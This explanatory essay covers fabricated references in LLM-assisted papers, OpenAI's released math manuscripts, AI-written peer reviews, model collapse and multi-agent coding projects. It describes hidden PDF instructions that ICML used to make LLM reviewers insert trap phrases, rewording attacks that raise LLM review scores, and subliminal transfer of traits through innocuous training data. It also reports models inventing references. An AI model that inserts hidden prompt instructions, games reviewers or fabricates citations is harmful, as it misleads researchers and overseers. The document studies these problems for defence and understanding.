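By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Part of the excess could have another cause, such as delays in indexing recent work. But the rate was higher in fields and individual papers with more signs of LLM writing, and the researchers' alternative calculations gave similar results.

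The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Rejecting the few worst papers would therefore remove little of the problem. A paper with one false reference among 40 may be otherwise sound, and a referee who checks five of its references would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the false one.

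Existing checks catch some fabricated references. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts by August 2025. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references pass moderation, which does not include auditing reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated references were still present. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two thirds of fabricated references would get through both checks.

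Once published, a false reference can spread without further LLM use. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. An author who looks up a fabricated title may find such an entry and take it as confirmation. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their audit counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it consistently, so it would miss a fabrication that had spread widely enough. Nobody has measured how many later papers copy the average false reference. That number would show whether the problem grows by itself. LLMs also train on many of these papers.

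Fabricated references also spread credit unevenly. The real researchers they named had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. This conflicts with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding of broader citing, but papers with fabricated references are a special group, whose authors probably accepted a model's suggestions without checking them.

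One way to filter out invented references is to ask several models and keep only the references on which they agree. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models, and requiring at least three to agree raised the accuracy of their references from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models can invent the same thing, as with the 104 package names common to five models, so agreement does not prove that a reference is real. I also expect the filter to favour famous papers, because several models are more likely to remember them. Looking up the title is safer, but neither method shows whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider misuse of real references the more common problem, and there is no reliable way yet to detect it.

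### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to *Scientific American*, as cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The release therefore consisted mostly of the results of separate, bounded tasks, published together.

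The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI says that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error. The error rate can't be estimated from these 17 manuscripts, since a day was far too short for anyone to check the rest. But the withdrawals show how one mistake can carry over between papers that were each produced by a separate request.

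Mathematicians cannot check results as fast as the model produces them. If one referee needed a 40-hour week for each family, a first reading of all 372 would take more than seven years. Several hundred referees could do it in a week, but only a few people understand any given problem well enough. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician said that just going through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming.

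Formal proofs offer a way around this limit. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof and confirm only that the formal statement matches the claim. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that the check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. Most other scientific fields have no equivalent, because no program can confirm that an experiment happened as described.

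A paper can be unreliable even when it comes with a formal proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who learns the argument from the paper still relies on steps that the computer did not check.

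The remaining 58% of the main results need human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had seen cited other authors better than before. Poor citation had been a complaint in August, when Scientific American reported that experts spent days on a nearly 250-page OpenAI paper and found that two of its most exciting results used recent ideas without proper citation.

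Michael Douglas of Harvard University saw the release as the start of a new era for mathematics. If most of the results hold up, hundreds of open questions now have answers that would otherwise have taken years to find. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have limited the initial release to results readers could trust. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

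## AI-written peer reviews

Most papers are published by a journal or conference only after other researchers in the field have read them and advised an editor whether to accept them. Each reviewer judges one paper, but readers rely on the combined result to decide what to trust, because they don't have time to check every paper they cite. In computer science, conferences largely take the place of journals. Some conferences publish their reviews, so most of the evidence on AI-written reviews comes from them.

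Small weaknesses in reviewing build up because authors can send a rejected paper to another venue. Suppose 1,000 sound and 1,000 unsound papers are each submitted to up to four venues, and each venue accepts 60% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones it receives. About 974 sound and 478 unsound papers are published, so a third of the published papers are unsound. If reviewers become more lenient and each venue accepts 25% of the unsound papers, 684 are published and the unsound share rises to 41%. An editor who doesn't know which papers are unsound would notice only a few more acceptances.

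The calculation assumes that each venue judges a paper independently. If reviewers everywhere relied on the same model, resubmission would help an unsound paper less, but a flaw that the model cannot detect would pass review at every venue.

### How common AI-written reviews are

Liang and colleagues compared word frequencies, as in the mixture estimates for papers. They estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 16.9% of the review sentences at EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, according to Wu, Ho and colleagues. The longest record comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. *The AI Review Lottery*, by Latona and colleagues, found LLM assistance in at least 15.8% of ICLR's 2024 reviews, according to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*.

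*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) classifies 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews as more than 15% LLM-written, almost twice the previous year's share. It classifies about 49% of metareviews the same way. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, write metareviews that weigh up the reviews and recommend a decision.

The widely reported claim that AI wrote about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 comes from one analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's classifier labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated, and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), summarising a *Nature* article, gives the total as 75,800 reviews, which is consistent with the 21% figure. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) lists the analysis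 as an industry report without peer review.

Pangram, which sells the classifier, tested it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. But those reviews include none polished by an LLM, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can tell AI editing from AI drafting, which is as hard in reviews as it is in papers. When Saha and colleagues tested five detectors, the detectors often classed polished human reviews as LLM-written. The 21% is therefore good evidence that LLMs supplied most of the wording of about a fifth of the reviews, but the reviewer may have supplied the judgement in some of them.

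For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a sample of reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) through Pangram. It classed 52.2% of the reviews as human-written where the conference banned LLM use, and 37.0% where it allowed limited use. It classed the rest as mixed or AI-generated, so the share of these is comparable with ICLR's "more than half" and not with its 21%. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 50.5% of 1,311 ICML reviewers reported using an LLM. The 2026 figure from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is for papers instead of reviews. Pangram detected AI text in every section of 28.2% of the 969 submissions to the conference's position-paper track.

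### Help for reviewers and replacement of reviewers

A reviewer may use an LLM only to correct the grammar of a review based on their own reading and judgement, or may upload the paper and submit the LLM's output with little contribution of their own. Much actual use falls between the two.

The clearest test of whether LLMs can help reviewers is a randomised trial by Thakkar and colleagues, with more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. Some reviewers received LLM feedback only after writing their reviews, so their own judgement came first, and they could revise the text or ignore the advice. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative, though a more informative review can still be wrong.

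When reviewers choose how to use an LLM, their scores tend to be higher. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper across 10,945 ICLR papers, each with at least one LLM-assisted review and at least one without signs of LLM use. For papers that showed no signs of LLM writing, the LLM-assisted reviews gave scores 0.24 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Latona and colleagues also found higher scores, and a higher acceptance rate for papers that received LLM-assisted reviews. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers, and people who use LLMs may be more lenient anyway.

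The extra leniency went mostly to weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the others. When that review's score was 3 or less, scores in LLM-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones. For good papers the gap disappeared. Scores in reviews written entirely by GPT-4o were much less useful for distinguishing papers, because almost all of them were 6 or 7 whatever the paper's quality. People who use LLMs evidently correct some of this. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may distinguish papers better.

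LLMs also seem to change what reviews discuss. Wu, Zhang and colleagues analysed 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews going back to 2016, using a trained model to label which aspect of the paper each sentence addressed. After LLMs became available, reviews grew longer and more fluent, and gave more space to summary and clarity and less to originality and replicability. The difference was sharper between LLM-assisted reviews and other reviews. Authors already know what their paper contains, and editors can read the abstract, so the added summary is less useful to both than the judgements it displaces.

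Only the ICML 2026 comparison randomized whether reviewers could use LLMs. The conference's conservative policy banned them, while its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the conservative one and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed.

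| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated the reviews written under the permissive policy very slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. In an earlier experiment, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

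The researchers also randomly assigned willing reviewers to a policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores differed by 0.002 points (interval −0.067 to 0.071). This is compatible with the leniency at ICLR, because the policy changed reviewers' behavior only modestly. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% without it, a gap of about 13 points. If each of those additional AI-assisted reviews scored a paper 0.14 points higher, which is roughly the ICLR gap converted to ICML's shorter scale, the average would rise by less than 0.02. The trial provides good evidence that allowing limited help has little effect on scores, but almost none about reviews that an LLM writes alone.

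Neither comparison measured how much reviews of the same paper agreed, so the averages also cannot show whether reviewers who consulted the same model repeated its objections.

### When an LLM helps to write both the paper and the review

LLMs make papers quicker to write, so conferences receive more of them. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Reviewers with too much to read turn to LLMs, and several ICML reviewers gave overload as their reason for breaking the rules on LLM use. If the resulting reviews let more weak papers through, authors have more reason to submit weak papers. The evidence is weakest for this last step. Area chairs, not reviewers, make the recommendations, and at ICLR the final decision matched the scores of LLM-assisted reviews less often than those of human ones (73.8% compared with 77.7%).

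A separate worry is that models may favour text that resembles their own, as some laboratory studies have found. The raw averages at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 seem to show this:

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Paper without signs of LLM use | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

LLM-assisted reviews score ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews do, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points. But LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, making up 6.2% of the papers with the lowest quality scores and 2.2% of those with the highest, and LLM-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers, whether or not those papers were LLM-assisted. When reviews of the same paper are compared, the difference shrinks to about 0.10 points, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

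A reviewer can appear to favour LLM-assisted papers without treating them any differently, because human reviewers score those papers lower on average. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human average by 1.38 points for ordinary papers and by 2.35 for LLM-assisted ones. GPT-4o's reviews show this pattern. GPT-4o was more lenient towards LLM-assisted papers across all of ICLR 2025, but the difference was close to zero among accepted papers at three conferences, where quality varies less.

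Sharma and colleagues conclude that the favouritism is spurious. A small preference remains possible, because the samples were small (29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers per quality group) and a second method showed extra leniency of about half a point for papers of middling quality.

Authors can still deliberately exploit LLM reviewers. Wu, Ho and colleagues cite two studies in which rewriting a paper without changing its content raised the score an LLM gave it. Their own experiment suggests that narrower tasks are harder to manipulate. They asked 11 open models whether a table or figure supported a claim, and most did not become significantly less accurate when an LLM had reworded the claim. Rewording a true claim to convince reviewers made all 11 models slightly less confident in it, and the drop was statistically significant for six.

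LLM reviewers may also be influenced by who wrote the paper. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) varied the author details shown to LLM reviewers and found that their reviews consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers avoid this problem, but many journals show them.

### Rules for the 2026 conferences

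ICLR required reviewers to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for the result. Reviewers could use an LLM for spelling and grammar, but having one write the whole review could violate the code of ethics. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that, after complaints about AI-written reviews, the organisers warned reviewers that they could have their own papers rejected if their reviews contained false claims or invented references.

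ICML adopted its two policies to try to satisfy both reviewers who already relied on LLMs and authors who "do not want to have their papers fed to LLMs" (*LLM Policy*). For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. The organisers never assigned the ban to a reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy.

To enforce the policy on LLM use, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told an LLM to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of selecting any given pair was less than one in ten billion. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers checked each case by hand and deleted the reviews. They also rejected 497 papers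 by 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting, so co-authors had their papers rejected too. Area chairs then had to find new reviewers for some papers partway through the process.

This method is much less likely than a text classifier to falsely accuse honest reviewers. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human review in 1,000 would have produced about 50 false accusations.

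But the trap missed most violations. It flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, even though the survey excluded everyone the trap caught. Before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, so models ignoring them explain little of the gap. The trap works only if a reviewer uploads the PDF and copies the output. It can't detect a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a proof and then writes the review themselves, or one who pastes in a finished draft for polishing.

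Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use, most often asking the LLM to suggest feedback or questions. Many said they had been unsure which uses were allowed. Some respondents wanted a complete ban because any permitted use would expand, while others thought an unenforceable rule punishes only honest people. A third suggestion was for conferences to supply an LLM and log its use.

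NeurIPS adopted a version of this for 2026. Reviewers may not share submissions with unsanctioned LLMs, and an experiment randomly assigns volunteers to review each paper without help, with an LLM built into the reviewing site, or with the same LLM and more structured guidance. Unlike in the ICML trial, the organisers directly control the tool reviewers use.

### Official AI reviews

A conference can also commission AI reviews openly. One argument for doing so is that human reviewing is weak. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Labelling an AI review also lets authors and area chairs discount it, which they cannot do when a reviewer submits the same text as their own.

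*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in turn, running code to test calculations and searching the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, and each cost under a dollar.

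In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. Respondents also said the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

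These results measure how useful people found the reviews, and a confident but false criticism could have persuaded some of them. The respondents also chose to take part, and their 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the papers. Biswas and colleagues built the system they evaluated, and OpenAI donated the computing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a study at EMNLP 2026 that is meant to compare the factual accuracy of AI reviews as well as their usefulness.

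Authors can also use a similar tool before they submit. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, a Google system gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers, according to ICML. This is probably a good use of AI, since authors can correct mistakes before anyone else spends time on them. But an official review by a similar model will then find fewer mistakes, much as a model finds fewer in code that a coding agent running the same model has already checked.

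## AI output as training data for later models

Developers train language models on large collections of public text and code, so one model's output can become training data for the next. Much of this data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web about once a month. Developers remove duplicates and text they consider low-quality from the scans, then train on the rest. People use the new model to write more pages, and later scans collect those too.

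### How much new web text comes from AI

The best estimate is that about 35% of newly published English web pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from about zero before ChatGPT. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took monthly samples from the Internet Archive covering August 2022 to May 2025. They used the oldest saved copy of each page to approximate its publication date. They then ran Pangram, the classifier that others applied to conference reviews, on the longest paragraph of each page, leaving out paragraphs of fewer than 100 words.

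Two other estimates are similar. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that in a July 2026 scan, over a third of the English pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's description of its method, and these may not be typical. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that about half of new English articles since early 2025 were written mainly by AI. That estimate covers only articles and lists, which are probably easier to produce with AI than many other pages.

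AI's share of all pages, old and new, is much less certain. Bestvater and colleagues estimated it at 10% of English pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put it at 32.8% of English-only pages a month later, and at about 24% for all languages. Both teams used Common Crawl and the open version of Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and corrected for the detector's errors, but it isn't clear that these choices explain a threefold gap. If the 32.8% figure is right, then by August either AI's share of new English pages had risen well above 35% or sites had rewritten many of their old pages.

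### Learning only from the previous model

Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality when each generation of models learns from the output of earlier ones. A simple example uses a bell curve in place of a language model. The first curve is fitted to *n* real data points by estimating its centre and its variance, a measure of spread. Each later curve is fitted the same way, but only to *n* new points drawn from the previous curve.

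The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own average. The points lie closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. With samples of *n* points, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* in every round. With *n* = 100, it falls to 99% of the original after one round and about 37% after 100. The centre also drifts, because each sample's average differs from the previous centre by chance. After 100 rounds, it has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

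Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but it does not prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero. The average over many runs stays level only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. With *n* = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13% without it.

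Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points in each round. With a million points per round, the variance estimated in the usual way would be expected to fall by only 0.01% over 100 rounds.

Rare items disappear much sooner. Suppose each round replaces a body of text with a new one of the same length, drawing every word at random according to its frequency in the last. The formula that Suresh and colleagues derive gives the chance that a word is still present after ten rounds:

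| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of surviving ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | Almost 100% |

A reviewer could read every sentence of the tenth text and find nothing wrong, because the problem is the content that has been lost.

The first prominent result on language models came from Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in 2024. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as reported in the 2023 preprint. Shumailov's team trained a small existing model further on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text that its predecessor had generated. The models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, whereas the bell curve's error keeps growing. Later models also began to produce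 text that the original would never have produced.

### When new data joins the old

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that existing web data remains available after a model is trained. In their experiments, error on real data kept growing when they replaced the data in every round, but stayed bounded when they kept the original data and added each model's output to it.

The bell curve shows why. If every batch has the same size and joins the earlier ones, the second batch is half of all the data, so its sampling error moves the centre only half as far as it would alone. The third batch's error counts for a third, and so on. The variance of the total drift is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first fit, however many rounds follow. Under replacement, every new error counts in full. For *n* = 100, the results after 100 rounds are:

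| | Each batch replaces the last | Each batch joins the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected variance left | 37% | 98% |
| Typical drift of the centre, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The second column assumes that no real data arrives after the first batch. But on the web, people keep writing, and a developer often cannot tell their text from a model's. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this case, in which each new batch mixes real and generated points and the fit treats them alike. They multiply the real share of each batch by the batch's share of all the data so far, then add up these products over the rounds. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if this sum grows without limit. Any constant share of real data, even 1%, is enough.

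However, the convergence can be extremely slow. While less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the centre improves at the best possible rate, so halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. With equal batches, halving the error takes about four times as much data when 75% of each batch is synthetic, and about 32 times as much at 90%. The estimated synthetic share of new English web text is not far below half, or may already be above it. But a curve with two parameters is a crude stand-in for a language model, and web text is not a random sample of model output, since people choose and edit what they publish. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures, and the results were consistent with the theory.

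Other researchers are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one paper in which collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and another which argues that accumulation only delays it. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it counted any increase in error as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who defined collapse as error that grows without limit, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

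Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare content, and nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their conclusion is not an independent assessment of that paper. The loss of rare content fits the word example, and web content may already be becoming less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. They found no significant evidence that factual accuracy had fallen.

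### What filtering can and cannot do

A developer can try to remove AI text before training, but detectors make too many mistakes to remove all of it. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text in one benchmark, and flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of which must have been written by people. If 32.8% of pages contain AI text, a filter with those error rates would reduce the share to about 12.5%. The filter would do much worse in other languages, where the detector caught only 36% of AI text.

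Developers can also choose sources by reputation. In August 2026, only about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites contained AI text. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, which are those that other well-linked sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central. But the least central sites include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, where people write about things that few others mention. A developer who dropped them all would lose rare human text even without model collapse.

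Some remedies change the training instead. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), models skip words they already predict with high confidence, which filters out much of what is typical of machine text. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the mitigation methods it reviews assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels for it. None of these is usually true for a developer who collects text from the open web. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. This condition is stricter than Turgeman and Tirer's, but developers can respond in much the same way, by keeping old human text and continuing to collect new text from people.

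### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Collapse changes what a whole collection contains. Cloud and colleagues described a different effect in their 2025 paper "Subliminal Learning", in which a model acquires a trait from training data that contain no mention of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the "student", on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the trait, and may name cats as its favourite animal and begin its answer with "Purrfect!"

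Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. Numbers from a teacher generally passed on the trait only when the student was built on the same starting model.

A simplified calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change *d* to the parameters it shared with the student. For any input, let *g* list how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g*·*d*. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of (*g*·*d*)*g*. The part of this step along *d* is proportional to (*g*·*d*)², which cannot be negative. Training on any of the teacher's output, even numbers, therefore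 moves the student in the direction of *d*, or at least not against it. If the student started from different parameters, the difference between the outputs would have no such relation to *d*, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this.

The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size, and researchers disagree about how often the effect matters in practice. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If so, the risk may be small for developers who retrain all of a model's parameters. The paper studied open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so it does not establish whether LoRA explains the effect in the models where Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably.

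Approving training data item by item offers little protection against such a transfer, because no single item contains the trait. Suppose a trait made a teacher write even numbers 51% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody could see this in one sequence of ten numbers. In 10,000 such sequences, about 51,000 of the 100,000 numbers would be even, more than six standard deviations above the expected 50,000. An automatic test of the whole dataset would easily find the difference, but only if its designer knew to count even numbers. Deleting suspicious items would not help either, because no individual item stands out.

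Traits can pass between models in this way only if the models share a starting model. Developers normally begin a large new model from random parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model whose main training had started from its predecessor's parameters. Web text by older models should therefore not pass on traits in this way during main training. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write training examples for another version built on the same base. If the first version has an unnoticed fault, the examples could pass it on even if a reviewer has read and approved each one. Reviewers also couldn't tell from reading the examples which model wrote them, so the developer would need a record of each example's origin to know whether the two models shared a base.

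## Checks and limits that apply to the whole system

Careful review of each change reduces the number of flaws that enter a program. In the projects that Xia and Miller studied, agents' code needed somewhat more upkeep where teams merged more changes without review. But someone reviewing a single change cannot see a fault that depends on another change, or one that arises because nobody made a change that was needed.

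Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had a fault of this kind in 2026, after its developers used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun keeps a list of file names, and the original code added space for it in blocks of 2,048. The translated code used 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, this cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it. Two AI reviewers had checked every line. A labelled placeholder is reasonable in an unfinished program, and this one became a fault only because the work ended without replacing it.

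### Three programs built from many agent sessions

Three builders have described large programs that agents wrote in many separate pieces. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. A session claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and released the claim. No agent coordinated the others. Sumner, who created Bun, had up to 64 Claude agents translating, reviewing and fixing code at once. The third program is the product that Codex wrote for Lopopolo's team at OpenAI.

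| | C compiler | Bun in Rust | Codex product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines, from 535,496 in Zig | About a million lines |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days until the merge | Five months |
| People | One researcher | One engineer | Three engineers, later seven |
| Cost of the AI | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | Not stated |
| Reference for correct behaviour | Public test suites and GCC, an established compiler | Bun's own tests and the Zig code | Requirements that the team wrote from users' feedback |

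All three builders work for the company whose agents they used, and people seldom publish long accounts of projects that failed. The accounts are therefore good evidence of what is possible but weak evidence of what usually happens.

### Running the whole program

A test suite that runs at every merge checks how all the accepted changes behave together. When Carlini had agents build a compiler, he spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback they received, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added an automatic check to stop commits from breaking existing code. Even with this check, new features and fixes frequently broke what already worked, and he only partly succeeded in removing several of the compiler's remaining weaknesses, despite trying hard.

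Such tests also take time. Left alone, Carlini's agents would spend hours running them, so he gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could recognise its own regressions, but the samples differed between agents. If only one test reveals a fault, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Sixteen independent samples of that size would together cover about 81% of the suite.

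Bun's agents made as many as 695 commits in an hour, too many to test one by one. A team in that position can test changes in batches. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking something, a batch of 64 passes 53% of the time. When a single change makes the batch fail, the team can find it in about six more runs by repeatedly halving the range of suspect changes. Batching takes far fewer than 64 runs, but the faulty change stays in the program for longer, and other agents may build on it.

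A reference program can help find bugs for which nobody has written a test. When Carlini's agents began to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. He then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. This let each agent work on a different bug.

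Some pairs of files failed together although each worked alone, and Carlini needed another method to find them, probably because tests of small parts rarely reveal conflicts between parts. If Claude's compiler compiles a random half of the files, both members of a bad pair are in its share in a quarter of the runs. If it compiles a tenth, this happens in only one run in a hundred.

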